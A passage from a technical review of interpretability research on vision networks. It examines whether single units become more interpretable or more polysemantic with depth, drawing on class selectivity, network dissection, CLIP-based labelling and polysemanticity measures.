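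| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 → 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 → about 0.01 | down about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → about 0.07 | down 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.03 | down about 1% |

Even the smallest increase in selectivity tested reduced accuracy in all three networks. With a strong reward for selectivity, ResNet18's accuracy fell from about 52% to about 25%.

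The selectivity might have remained but been spread over combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest class selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum selectivity hardly changed. Information about classes may remain easy to recover close to the output even when single units are only weakly selective.

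The effect also depended on which layers the penalty covered, and class selectivity seems to matter more near the output. Applying the penalty to only the first three layers improved accuracy in ResNet18 and barely changed it in ResNet20. Applying it to only the last three improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and reduced ResNet20's.

Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly class-selective units from their trained CIFAR-10 networks tended to do less damage than removing other units. This relationship came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones. Ranadive and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in a trained ResNet-50. In the first three modules, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random, but in the last module it did more.

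ResNet-50 appears to need class selectivity in its early layers at the start of training, but much less afterward. When Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalized selectivity in the first three modules from the start, the trained network was clearly less accurate. When they began the penalty after the first pass through the training images, or later, accuracy was close to normal. They conclude that class-selective units in early and middle layers are mostly left over from a brief period when the network needs them. Some of the selectivity that researchers measure in those layers may therefore reflect how the network was trained more than what it uses once trained.

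### Why class selectivity is a poor measure of an edge detector

An edge detector can respond reliably and only to edges without strongly preferring any class, because almost every photograph contains edges. Suppose a unit responds only to vertical edges. Its average response is 0.6 for picket fences, which have many vertical edges, and 0.4 for the other classes. Its class selectivity is (0.6 − 0.4) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.2, which looks like weak selectivity even though the unit detects vertical edges without error.

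Now suppose another unit responds with a strength of 1 to two unrelated classes out of 1,000 and not at all to the rest. Its average response to the 999 classes other than the first is only about 0.001, even with the second class included, so its class selectivity is 0.998. The unit scores far above a pure edge detector, although it mixes two unrelated things. Class selectivity can therefore rise with depth whether mixing increases, decreases or stays the same in late layers.

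Early features are useful because many classes share them. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) also distinguish general-purpose features, such as orientation, from task-specific semantic features in *IRIS*, which measures orientation selectivity in vision transformers. We should expect a good early layer to have low class selectivity, and class selectivity does not measure how cleanly the layer's units respond to edges.

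Orientation selectivity also seems to matter in a way that class selectivity does not. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment by Ukita (2018) in which removing highly orientation-selective units reduced a convolutional network's accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Morcos and colleagues say they did not measure feature selectivity and that their conclusions may not extend to it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that examining class selectivity in single units "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That advice is reasonable for output classes, but the experiments behind it give no reason to dismiss curve or edge detectors.

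### Parts and properties that are not output classes

The stricter tests have the same problem in late layers. A unit that detects wheels will respond to cars, bicycles and trolleys, and a test that allows only one output class will count most of those responses as errors.

Unit 1199 could likewise be a good detector of something that Monarchs often have, such as a particular wing pattern. If it detected butterflies in general, that would explain at most about 6,500 of its tens of thousands of false alarms at the informedness threshold, because ImageNet has only five other butterfly classes, with at most 1,300 training photographs each. A pattern or texture that occurs in many classes could explain more, and would also explain why the unit doesn't respond to Monarchs whose pattern is hidden or too small. To test this hypothesis, someone would have to label the images for that property and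 measure the unit's recall and false alarms again.

Gale and colleagues partly accept this point. They describe unit 1199 as responding to unknown features weakly correlated with Monarchs, and say that how selective a unit must be to count as an object detector is a question of terminology. Their conclusion that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers is therefore convincing for ImageNet's classes, but too broad for objects and parts that those classes don't cover. The bus results extend the conclusion to some units that researchers had named using a different set of concepts, but only for one object.

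Their objection to relying on the strongest responses doesn't depend on which concept is correct. It applies equally to many of the late units that Zhou and colleagues labelled from top images and to early units that the Circuits team classified quickly. The curve detectors are an exception, because the team also examined their weak and moderate responses.

The strict tests give less direct evidence about depth. They cover only AlexNet's last three hidden layers and a few late units in two other networks, so they can't show whether early units would do better at detecting edges or colours. A fair comparison would apply the same criteria for recall and false alarms to every layer, and test each layer on concepts its units could plausibly detect.

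## Whether the concept dataset creates the trend

Broden, the dataset network dissection uses to label units, contains far more of the concepts that late layers detect than of those that early layers detect. Of the entries in its six categories, 93% are objects, parts or scenes, and only 58 are textures or colours. A layer of perfect edge detectors would match almost none of them. Some of the rise in interpretability with depth could therefore come from the choice of concepts, and the size of this effect has to be known before the rise can be attributed to the networks.

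### Missing labels

Broden has no labels for orientation, curvature or spatial frequency (how fine or coarse a pattern is), although many of the clean early units that the Circuits team documented in InceptionV1 respond to these properties. Its texture label "lined" covers lines in every direction. Broden's labels also leave out words such as "left" and "top", so InceptionV1's units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads could at best share a general label.

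Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit won't score well if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. A missing concept can also lead to a wrong label, because the method still gives the unit its best available match. For example, Zhou and colleagues show a unit in AlexNet's conv4 that people described as "horizontal lines" but network dissection labelled "crosswalk".

The weak object labels that network dissection gave to low-level units in InceptionV1's mixed3b are probably errors of the same kind. The best match for unit 372 was "cat", although the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing left. The label matched because photographs of cats contain whiskers, but it names the whole animal when the unit responds to one small detail.

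Missing labels can therefore bias the results in either direction. An early unit whose concept has no label may score below the threshold and drop out of the count of detectors, which makes the rise with depth look steeper. Or it may pass the threshold by matching an object label, which adds an object detector to the early layer and makes the shift towards objects look more gradual. A category with 584 classes is also more likely than one with 11 to produce the best match by chance.

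However, including many objects in the dataset doesn't guarantee that units will match them. Freiesleben points out that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit in ResNet. When Zhou and colleagues applied Broden to AlexNets trained without human labels, they found relatively few object detectors in conv5, so the dataset can't be the only reason that supervised networks have so many.

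### Comparing the labels with what people saw

To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of depth, we need an independent judgement of what each unit detects. The human descriptions of the scene-trained AlexNet's units provide one. Zhou and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if raters accepted its description as valid.

For the interpretable units, raters then judged both the human description and the label from network dissection. They saw fifteen images with the unit's strongest regions highlighted and decided whether the phrase described most of them. The researchers mixed the two kinds of phrase at random and didn't tell the raters where each came from.

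| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Dissection labels accepted | Share of all units with a good human description | Share of all units with a good dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 59% | 82% | 37% | 49% | 22% |
| conv2 | 49% | 76% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| conv3 | 64% | 83% | 54% | 53% | 35% |
| conv4 | 67% | 82% | 59% | 55% | 40% |
| conv5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 69% | 54% |

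The last two columns show the share of interpretable units multiplied by each acceptance rate. They are rough estimates, because network dissection may have found good labels for some of the units that people couldn't describe.

The share of units that people could describe rises by a factor of 1.3 from conv1 to conv5, while the share with a good dissection label rises by a factor of 2.4. At first sight, the labelling accounts for most of the difference between the layers. If network dissection had labelled the interpretable units in every layer as well as it did those in conv5, the share of well-labelled units would have risen from 42% to 54%, or by 12 percentage points instead of 32.

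But this calculation overstates Broden's effect. People's own descriptions also did worse in conv1 than in conv5, so early units must be somewhat harder to describe by any method. The last two columns of the table allow for this by showing that the share of units with a good human description rises by 20 points, compared with 32 for dissection labels. On this comparison, Broden and the scoring method could explain about 12 of the 32 points, or a little over a third of the rise.

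Almost all of this difference comes from conv1, where raters accepted dissection labels less than half as often as human descriptions. In the other four layers, they accepted dissection labels 65% to 78% as often, with no steady trend. From conv2 to conv5, the share of well-labelled units rises by a factor of 1.8 for human descriptions and 2.0 for dissection labels. Poor coverage is therefore a good explanation for the very low figure in conv1, but it explains little of the rise after that.

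Part of the remaining 20-point rise could reflect how easily people can name things, since Bau and colleagues suggest that people agree more easily on objects and parts than on shapes and textures. This experiment can't show how much of the rise this explains.

### Which labels failed

Zhou and colleagues also report acceptance rates by category. In each cell of the table, the first number is the rate for human descriptions and the second is the rate for dissection labels.

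| Category of the human description | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92% / 44% | 80% / 53% | 82% / 55% | 84% / 42% | 100% / 67% |
| Texture | 68% / 26% | 81% / 58% | 83% / 42% | 81% / 54% | 96% / 39% |
| Material | – | 50% / 50% | 100% / 50% | 78% / 89% | 100% / 75% |
| Part | – | – | 92% / 85% | 94% / 71% | 88% / 75% |
| Object | 50% / 0% | 68% / 59% | 84% / 57% | 83% / 65% | 90% / 75% |
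| Scene | – | 25% / 50% | 67% / 53% | 71% / 29% | 81% / 86% |

Some of these figures cover very few units. The 0% for objects in conv1, for example, comes from two units.

Texture labels are poor in late layers too. In conv5, raters accepted almost all the human descriptions of texture units but only 39% of the dissection labels, a lower rate than in conv2. These poor labels hardly affect conv5's total because texture units make up only 12% of its interpretable units, compared with a third in conv1.

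Object labels improve from 57% in conv3 to 75% in conv5. The same 584 object classes are available for both layers, so the number of classes can't explain the improvement. Either conv5 units match whole objects better, or people are more willing to accept an object's name when the highlighted regions are larger.

Raters accepted 37% of conv1's labels and 71% of conv5's. If conv5 had kept its acceptance rate in each category but had conv1's mixture of mostly colour and texture units, raters would have accepted about 58% of its labels. This suggests that about 21 points of the rise came from better labels within categories and 13 from the shift towards categories that Broden covers better. The estimate depends heavily on the 12 colour units in conv5, so it shows only that both effects are probably substantial.

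The most surprising figure is the 44% for colours in conv1. Colour units make up 36 of the layer's 57 interpretable units, and people had little trouble describing them. Broden labels the colour of every pixel, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the low figure. Some units may respond to a boundary between two colours, which no single name describes. Network dissection's method of scoring matches also puts colours at a disadvantage.

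### The limit on scores for common concepts

A concept's highest possible IoU falls as the concept becomes more common. If *m* is the share of all pixels in a unit's mask (about 0.005) and *p* is the larger share that the concept fills, then

highest possible IoU = *m* ÷ *p* = 0.005 ÷ *p*

This is why no unit can count as a detector of a colour that fills more than 12.5% of the pixels.

Less common colours can pass the threshold, but only if the unit is very precise. If a share *q* of the mask lies on the concept, the intersection is *qm* and the union is *p* + *m* − *qm*. Setting the IoU to 0.04 and solving for *q* gives

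*q* = (0.04 ÷ 1.04) × (1 + *p* ÷ *m*)

| Share of pixels the concept fills | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 9.1% (average colour) | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | impossible |

The single threshold is about nine times as strict for an average colour as for a small object. A unit with half its mask on the object therefore counts as a detector of it, but a unit with half its mask on the colour doesn't.

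Together, the eleven colours cover every pixel, so some must cover much more than the average share and others much less. Grey, brown and black probably each exceed 12.5% in a dataset with many images of rooms and streets. Rarer colours are easier to detect. In the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, MIT CSAIL lists a "red" unit in conv1 with an IoU above 0.1, which is possible only if red covers less than 5% of the pixels.

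The same limit affects which label a unit receives. There are 47 textures, so an average texture fills about 2% of the area of the texture photographs. A unit that responds only to an average colour has an IoU of 0.055 for that colour. If the unit is about as active in the texture photographs as elsewhere, a texture that covers 28% of its mask there would score slightly higher. Network dissection would then label the unit with that texture, and a rater who saw fifteen patches of the same colour would reject the label. This could explain many of the failed colour labels in conv1, though not necessarily all of them.

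The 0.04 limit makes counts of detectors rise more steeply with depth than the human judgements do. In the MIT CSAIL lists, the share of units above the limit is 2.9 times as high in conv5 as in conv1, while the share that people could describe is 1.3 times as high. The conv1 list comes from a network trained on ImageNet, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

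A fair score would have to subtract the overlap expected by chance, as well as divide each IoU by its highest possible value. With the division alone, a mask placed at random would score about 0.5 for any concept that filled half the pixels.

### Labels that combine several concepts

Combining existing concepts is one way to widen the vocabulary. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled units with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They began with single concepts, as network dissection does, and repeatedly extended the ten best formulas by adding another concept with AND, OR or NOT. They tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places.

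The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some rise was inevitable, because a search over longer formulas includes the shorter ones. Individual cases are more informative. Network dissection labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that listed baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit had a fairly general function, and the dataset had no single name for it.

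Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and their formulas.

| What the unit appears to detect | Units | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts, such as several kinds of tower | 50 | 39% |
| One visual property shared by concepts with unrelated names | 28 | 22% |
| A narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue | 10 | 8% |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | 31% |

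The 28 units in the second row show that Broden also lacks labels for what some late units detect. One of them has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", objects with little in common except vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. This is the same kind of label that is missing for early units, a simple shape in a particular orientation. Better coverage would therefore raise the scores of some late units too, so it wouldn't necessarily remove the trend.

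The longer formulas also undermine the number of unique detectors as a measure of a layer. With single concepts, only 42% of the labels in this layer belonged to just one unit, and 15 units shared the label "pool table". With up to three concepts, 97% of the labels were unique, and with ten, all of them were, although the units were the same. If the vocabulary is fine enough, the number of unique detectors approaches the number of units. Late layers may have more unique detectors partly because Broden divides objects into hundreds of classes but colours into eleven.

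A person still has to decide whether the concepts in a formula belong together. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that this type of search can miss formulas that match the unit better, so a list of apparently unrelated objects could be a poor description of a unit that responds to one thing. Mu and Andreas also examined only one layer and left earlier layers as an open question, so their results can't show how the 22% or the 31% changes with depth.

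### Replacing Broden with ordinary words

CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions to judge how well a text fits an image. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses it to label units without any marked regions. The method runs a set of images through the network and records each unit's average response to each image. CLIP scores the same images against each word in a list. The unit's label is the word that best fits the images that activate it most, after a correction for words that would also fit many other units in the layer. The list can contain anything, but Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

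One study tested the effect of the vocabulary on the output layer of a ResNet-50, where the correct label for every unit is known. It kept the network, images and method the same and measured how close the chosen words were in meaning to the true class names, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average was 0.42 with Broden's concepts, 0.53 with 20,000 words and 0.97 with ImageNet's own class names. Training forces each of these units to represent a class, so the low scores came from the word lists, not the units. A layer of object detectors can therefore look poorly interpretable if the list lacks the objects they detect.

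To compare hidden layers, two evaluators rated from 0 to 1 how well the labels of randomly chosen units matched the ten images that most activated each unit. In a larger test, paid raters scored up to 200 units per layer from 1 (strong disagreement with the label) to 5. The ResNet-18 in the table was trained on Places and the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The names "layer1" to "layer4" refer to successive groups of layers after the first convolutional layer.

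| Layer | ResNet-18, evaluators | ResNet-50, evaluators | ResNet-18, paid raters | ResNet-50, paid raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| layer1 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| layer2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| layer3 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| layer4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

The first layer has the best labels in all four columns, whereas network dissection's labels for AlexNet were worst in conv1, its first layer. The networks differ, and raters may readily accept a single colour word, but such a complete reversal is hard to explain unless much of conv1's poor result came from Broden and its scoring method.

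Labels improve from layer3 to layer4 in every column, so some of the late rise remains with the new vocabulary. The improvement is clear in ResNet-18 but small in ResNet-50. The paid raters' averages also differ only modestly, since randomly chosen words still scored 2.61. Overall, label quality dips in the middle of the network rather than rising steadily. The middle layers may hold intermediate steps that have no common name, as mixed3b seems to.

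Oikarinen and Weng also looked beyond the ten strongest images. For some of the most interpretable units, they sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of responses. The labels usually matched the top 0.1%, but the top 1% and 5% began to include quite different things. Colours stayed consistent over a wider range than objects did, partly because an image set contains too few examples of any one object, such as a bus, to fill the wider ranges. A test based on ten images misses this advantage of the early units.

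### Replacing people's outlines with a model's

CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit responds. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) keeps the comparison of regions but uses a model that can outline whatever a user names, so adding a concept doesn't require people to mark it in thousands of images.

In one of their examples, a missing concept affected a unit's label. The unit, in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, appeared to respond to shops or shop windows, which weren't on the concept list. Its label was "trade name, brand name", with an IoU of 0.093. When they added the missing concepts, the new label included them and had a higher IoU.

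A more extreme case involves a network trained to identify bird species. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled its last convolutional layer using ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes in which people had outlined the objects. The matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.33, and "car", with 0.22. The network's training photographs were of birds, so the units were presumably responding to some shape, colour or texture that pool tables and cars share with birds. A high IoU for an object therefore doesn't show that a network has learned that object. When people rated the labels' relevance to the network's task from 1 to 5, the ADE20K labels averaged 1.51, compared with 4.30 for labels from a list of bird species, colours and body parts.

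A unit's labels can also change when the list of concepts stays the same. La Rosa and Gilpin divided each unit's responses into five ranges of strength and labelled each range twice, using the same images and concepts but people's outlines in one version and the model's in the other. The two versions shared 86% of their concepts in the weakest range but only 56% in the strongest, the range that other methods rely on. Many disagreements were minor, such as "CD player" in one version and "video player" in the other. But 19% of the concepts in the strongest range differed and rarely or never appeared together in the relevant images. Because the outlines alone cause this much variation, a small difference between two layers in the number of matched concepts would mean little.

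These experiments cover only last convolutional layers, so they show how unstable late labels can be but not whether early labels are more or less stable. La Rosa and Gilpin also found that the new models don't yet handle patterns well. Some units responded to similar patterns that no concept on the list described, and models that outline objects on request can't reliably outline a pattern. The researchers call for work on this because such patterns matter for explaining networks but receive little attention in ordinary image segmentation.

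### Do open vocabularies favour objects?

Even with a list of 20,000 words that includes plenty for colours and patterns, CLIP-Dissect can label a unit with something that usually has a colour or pattern instead of the colour or pattern itself. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, it labels a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater", a mistake that human annotators also made. A third unit responds to white backgrounds, which the method misses entirely because it isn't good at focusing on the background.

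The human test in the previous table wouldn't reliably catch such errors. If a stripe detector's ten strongest images all show zebras, a rater has no reason to reject "zebra". Conv1's high scores therefore show that the labels fit the images, but some labels may still describe something other than what the unit detects.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that can catch wrong labels. An image generator draws 50 pictures from a unit's label, and the researchers compare the unit's average response to these pictures with its response to ordinary photographs. If the label is right, the pictures should activate the unit more strongly than the photographs do. A score of 1 means that every generated picture activates the unit more strongly than every photograph, and 0.5 means that the label is no better than a guess. For output units of a ResNet-18, the correct class names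 scored 0.98 on average and random names 0.47.

Kopf and colleagues applied the test to four labelling methods, using 50 units from each of several layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The labels generally scored better in later layers. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which chooses from a dataset's labels, did fairly well throughout, though their scores fell somewhat in layers closer to the image. The two methods that produce longer descriptions often scored close to chance.

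This result may not support the view that later units are more interpretable, because the test favors objects. The image generator's prompt was "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. That works for a coffee mug, but it is unclear what a realistic close-up of "white areas" should show. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that image generators struggle with such descriptions and that low-level features are hard to put into words.

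The comparison photographs also cause a problem similar to the one that gives edge detectors low class selectivity. A unit that detects vertical edges perfectly will respond to the comparison photographs as well as to the generated pictures, so the label "vertical edges" could score little better than chance even though it is correct.

Drawings like those the Circuits team used for curves avoid both difficulties, because they don't require a word for each version or ordinary photographs for comparison. A similar set for edges, colours and spatial frequencies would test early layers without depending on how easily people can name what the units detect.

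## Whether late layers mix more when mixing is measured directly

Network dissection gives each unit one best label, so it can't show what else the unit responds to. The Circuits project found its mixed units by inspection and didn't count them. To find out whether late layers mix more, researchers need to measure whether the full set of a unit's strong responses falls into unrelated groups, and to do this for both early and late layers.

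Several groups have built direct measures of mixing since 2023. Most have applied them only to the last layers of a network, and only one group reports that mixing rises with depth.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score each unit in four steps.

1. Find the 50 places in a large image set where the unit responds most strongly, and crop a patch of the image around each.
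2. Pass each patch through CLIP, which turns it into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Patches that CLIP treats as similar get similar embeddings.
3. Sort the embeddings into two, three, four and five clusters, and keep the number of clusters that separates them best.
4. Calculate three scores, compare each with what chance would produce, and multiply the results.

| Score | Question | Calculation | Comparison with chance |
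|---|---|---|---|
| Separability (S) | Are the clusters compact and far apart? | (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*, averaged over patches | Rotate all the embeddings at random |
| Class alignment (Q) | Do the clusters match the photographs' class labels? | 2*I* ÷ (*H*₁ + *H*₂) | Shuffle the patches between clusters |
| Distinctness (D) | Does each cluster have one clear name? | Similarity to the best-matching phrase minus similarity to the next best, averaged over clusters | Use unrelated or shuffled phrases |

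In the formula for S, *a* is a patch's average distance to the other patches in its cluster, and *b* is its average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. In the formula for Q, *I* is the information that a patch's cluster gives about its class, and *H*₁ and *H*₂ measure how varied the classes and the clusters are. Q is 1 if each cluster contains exactly one class and 0 if clusters and classes are unrelated.

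Gupta and Kumar compare each real score with the scores of 20 random versions. They subtract the random versions' average from the real score and divide by the random versions' standard deviation to get *z*. They then convert *z* to a calibrated score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), which gives 0.5 when the real score equals the random versions' average. For example, if a unit's S is 0.30 and the random versions average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, *z* is 2 and the calibrated score is 0.88.

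The index is the product of three scores, so a unit needs high scores on all three to have a high index. A unit with 0.88 on each has an index of 0.68. If one score is only at chance (0.5), the index drops to 0.39, and if all three are at chance, it is 0.125.

### The rise from layer3 to layer4

Gupta and Kumar applied the index to layer3 and layer4 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 classes. The median layer4 unit had a higher index than three-quarters of the layer3 units. With so many units, a difference this large can't be an accident of sampling.

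Unit 1680 of layer4 has a high mixing score. About 54% of its top patches show vertical, column-like structures, and 46% show foliage and similar textures. Unit 1721, which responds consistently to dog faces, scores lower. Most of the high-scoring units split best into two or three clusters.

To test whether the clusters affect the units' responses, Gupta and Kumar chose ten high-scoring layer4 units. In each unit's images, they replaced the patch that activated the unit most with another patch and measured the change in the unit's response.

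| Replacement | Change in response |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | Increase of 0.15 on average |
| Patch from the unit's other cluster | Significant decrease |
| Patch from an unrelated unit | Significant decrease |
| Patch from the same cluster, inserted elsewhere in the image | Almost none |

The clusters evidently capture a difference that affects the units. But the decrease in the second row is odd for a unit that responds to two things. If cat faces and car fronts both excite a unit strongly, replacing a cat face with a car front should barely change the response. One cluster may excite these units much more than the other, or the units may depend on what surrounds the patch. All ten units come from layer4, so the test gives no information about depth.

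### What the index rewards

The comparison covers only the second half of the network. Layer3 begins well after the point where other networks detect edges and curves, so even a perfect index could show only that mixing increases from one late stage to a later one.

The class-alignment score can miss mixing of simple features, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose an early unit responds to vertical edges and to the color red. Half of its 50 top patches show one and half the other, and each patch comes from a different class, since edges and red things appear everywhere. Q is then 0.30 both before and after any shuffling, because with one patch per class the clusters always match the classes equally well. The calibrated score is therefore 0.5, the level of chance. A late unit with 25 patches from one class of cat and 25 from one class of car has a Q of 1 and a calibrated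 score close to 1. Both units mix two unrelated things, but class alignment alone gives the late one nearly twice the index.

Distinctness has a similar bias. CLIP compares each cluster with phrases built from 267 concepts, and 200 of these are the class names of Tiny-ImageNet. The score also doesn't compare one cluster's name with another's, so a unit with two clusters that both clearly show dogs can get a high D, even though dogs in two poses are related.

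Gupta and Kumar's descriptions of the top-scoring units suggest that the index partly measures how easy the units are to name. In layer3 these units respond to things like fur, stripes and arches, and in layer4 to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. Each of these would ordinarily describe a pure unit. The change from layer3 to layer4 is the familiar shift from textures to objects and their parts.

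The separability score, S, should be less biased towards objects, but its comparison with chance can't work as described. Rotating a set of points doesn't change the distances between them. S depends only on those distances, so it should be the same after rotation, apart from small differences due to how the clustering algorithm starts. Every unit's calibrated S should then be about 0.5, and S should be useless for distinguishing real units from random ones.

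Gupta and Kumar report the opposite. They could tell real layer4 units from random versions perfectly using S alone, scoring 1.000 where guessing would score 0.5. The score for layer3 was 0.960. They write both that rotations preserve distances and that rotations destroy the structure S measures. Their program presumably used something other than plain rotations for the comparison, but the paper doesn't link to the code. If the program did use plain rotations, S multiplied every unit's index by roughly the same number, and the whole difference between the layers came from the two scores that favour nameable objects.

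The index also ranks units inconsistently. Gupta and Kumar's rankings from the top 40 and top 50 patches had a correlation of only 0.42, although the 40 should all be among the 50. They also calculated D for 200 units with two versions of CLIP's text encoder, and the correlation was about 0.21. They acknowledge that distinctness depends on the model that supplies the words. A layer's median can be stable even if its units' ranks are not, so these results don't refute the difference between layer3 and layer4. But a high index is weak evidence that any particular unit is polysemantic.

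The same researchers, Gupta and Kumar, have since proposed another measure in *DPMI* (2026), where they write that the field lacks a principled continuous score for polysemanticity. Their new index estimates how many groups a unit's responses form and how far apart the groups are. Its correlation with the true answer was 0.755 on an artificial benchmark, but 0.255 on a small transformer trained to do modular arithmetic, where the answer came from an independent analysis. In their main comparison, units in language models were more polysemantic than units in vision models.

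A simpler score avoids both class labels and phrases. *DUNE* takes CLIP embeddings of a unit's 30 strongest examples, divides them into two clusters, and subtracts the similarity of the two cluster centres from 1. An early unit could in principle score as high as a late one. But the algorithm produces two clusters even for a pure unit, so the score needs a sound comparison with chance. *DUNE* applies the score to a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network.

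### Splitting a unit by its inputs

The Polysemanticity Index and the two-cluster score both depend on CLIP's measure of similarity. Another approach is to trace which earlier units in the network caused each response. If cat faces activate a unit through one set of earlier units and car fronts through another, the unit combines two separate detectors.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, do this for the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit. For each image they calculate how much every unit *i* in the previous layer contributed to the response of unit *k*:

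contribution of *i* = *A*ᵢ × ∂*A*ₖ/∂*A*ᵢ

Here *A*ᵢ is the earlier unit's activity, and the derivative is how much *A*ₖ changes for a small change in *A*ᵢ. The method then clusters the images by their lists of contributions. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit, and the method assigns a new image to the cluster its contributions most resemble.

Dreyer and colleagues examined the last layer before the output in three ResNets. In ResNet-50, one unit responded to lipstick and boars, and another to printed letters and orcas. To estimate how common such units are, they clustered CLIP embeddings of each unit's image patches and measured how much more similar the patches were within clusters than before clustering. The increase was large for a few hundred of the 2,048 units, and they conclude that most units are fairly monosemantic. But they describe three of five randomly chosen units as polysemantic,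 so the proportion depends considerably on the threshold for calling a unit polysemantic.

The result roughly agrees with that of Mu and Andreas, who judged that 31% of the units they sampled from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 responded to at least some unrelated concepts. By both estimates, most units at the end of a network do not mix unrelated things, which rules out the most extreme view of how much mixing depth brings. Mixing could still increase by a smaller amount with depth, because neither study gives a comparable figure for an early layer.

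Layer width does not clearly explain mixing either. Splitting improved the units of ResNet-34 less than those of ResNet-101, which may mean that ResNet-34 has fewer mixed units. Yet its layer has only 512 units, a quarter as many as in ResNet-101. If a shortage of units were the main cause of mixing, the narrower layer would probably have more mixed units, although the larger network may also have more features to store. Dreyer and colleagues leave the comparison for later work.

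One of their examples shows how CLIP can count a single feature as two. Unit 271 responds to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the sails of toy windmills. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters, but the contributions from earlier units are similar for both, so the unit is pure in terms of what the network computes. A CLIP-based measure would classify it as polysemantic, and could misclassify any unit that detects a shape or texture shared by different objects.

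Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also compare inputs from the previous layer, but start from the network's output classes. A unit is a candidate if, for each of two or more classes, it supplies more than 3% of its layer's total contribution to the class score in at least 75% of that class's images. For each class, they average the contributions that the previous layer's units make to the candidate. They count the unit as polysemantic if the averages for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical proportions. For example, unit 1660 of ResNet-50 is important for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47.

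They then rebuild the network with the unit split in two. One new unit loses the connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the other loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Both still carry whatever the two classes share, so a third unit subtracts the duplicate to keep the original output the same. Averaged over all the units they split, the first two new units responded to their own classes at 114% and 125% of the original strength, and slightly negatively to the other class. The third unit's response was close to zero. The two responses in these units therefore come through largely separate connections.

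However, separate routes into a unit can carry related features. InceptionV1's dog-head unit combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads, and the network's complex Gabor units combine filters for opposite directions of contrast. A method that splits units by their inputs could divide both, though Olah and colleagues would count them as pure. If it were applied to every layer, it might find the most "mixing" wherever a network builds tolerance to pose or contrast, including in some of the earliest layers.

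Hesse and colleagues studied only ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. They chose it partly because they suspected that units with more meaningful concepts would be easier to split, and they note that a definition based on class labels may suit later layers better. The 3% threshold is also high, since the average share per unit in a layer of 2,048 units is only 0.05%. A unit that mixes several things but matters little to any one class would never become a candidate.

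### Asking people to predict a unit's response

The best evidence that includes early layers comes from a different kind of test, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then had to pick which of two new images would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

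The study covered 767 units in nine networks, with about 30 people judging each unit. For each network, the researchers picked layers at random and then a unit from each, so wide late layers didn't dominate the sample. They left out the very first convolutional layers.

In most of the networks, a layer's position had little relation to how well people did. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained with CLIP's method on 400 million captioned images. People did clearly better on the later layers of these two networks. The correlation was much smaller when the same architectures were trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that very large training sets may make late layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

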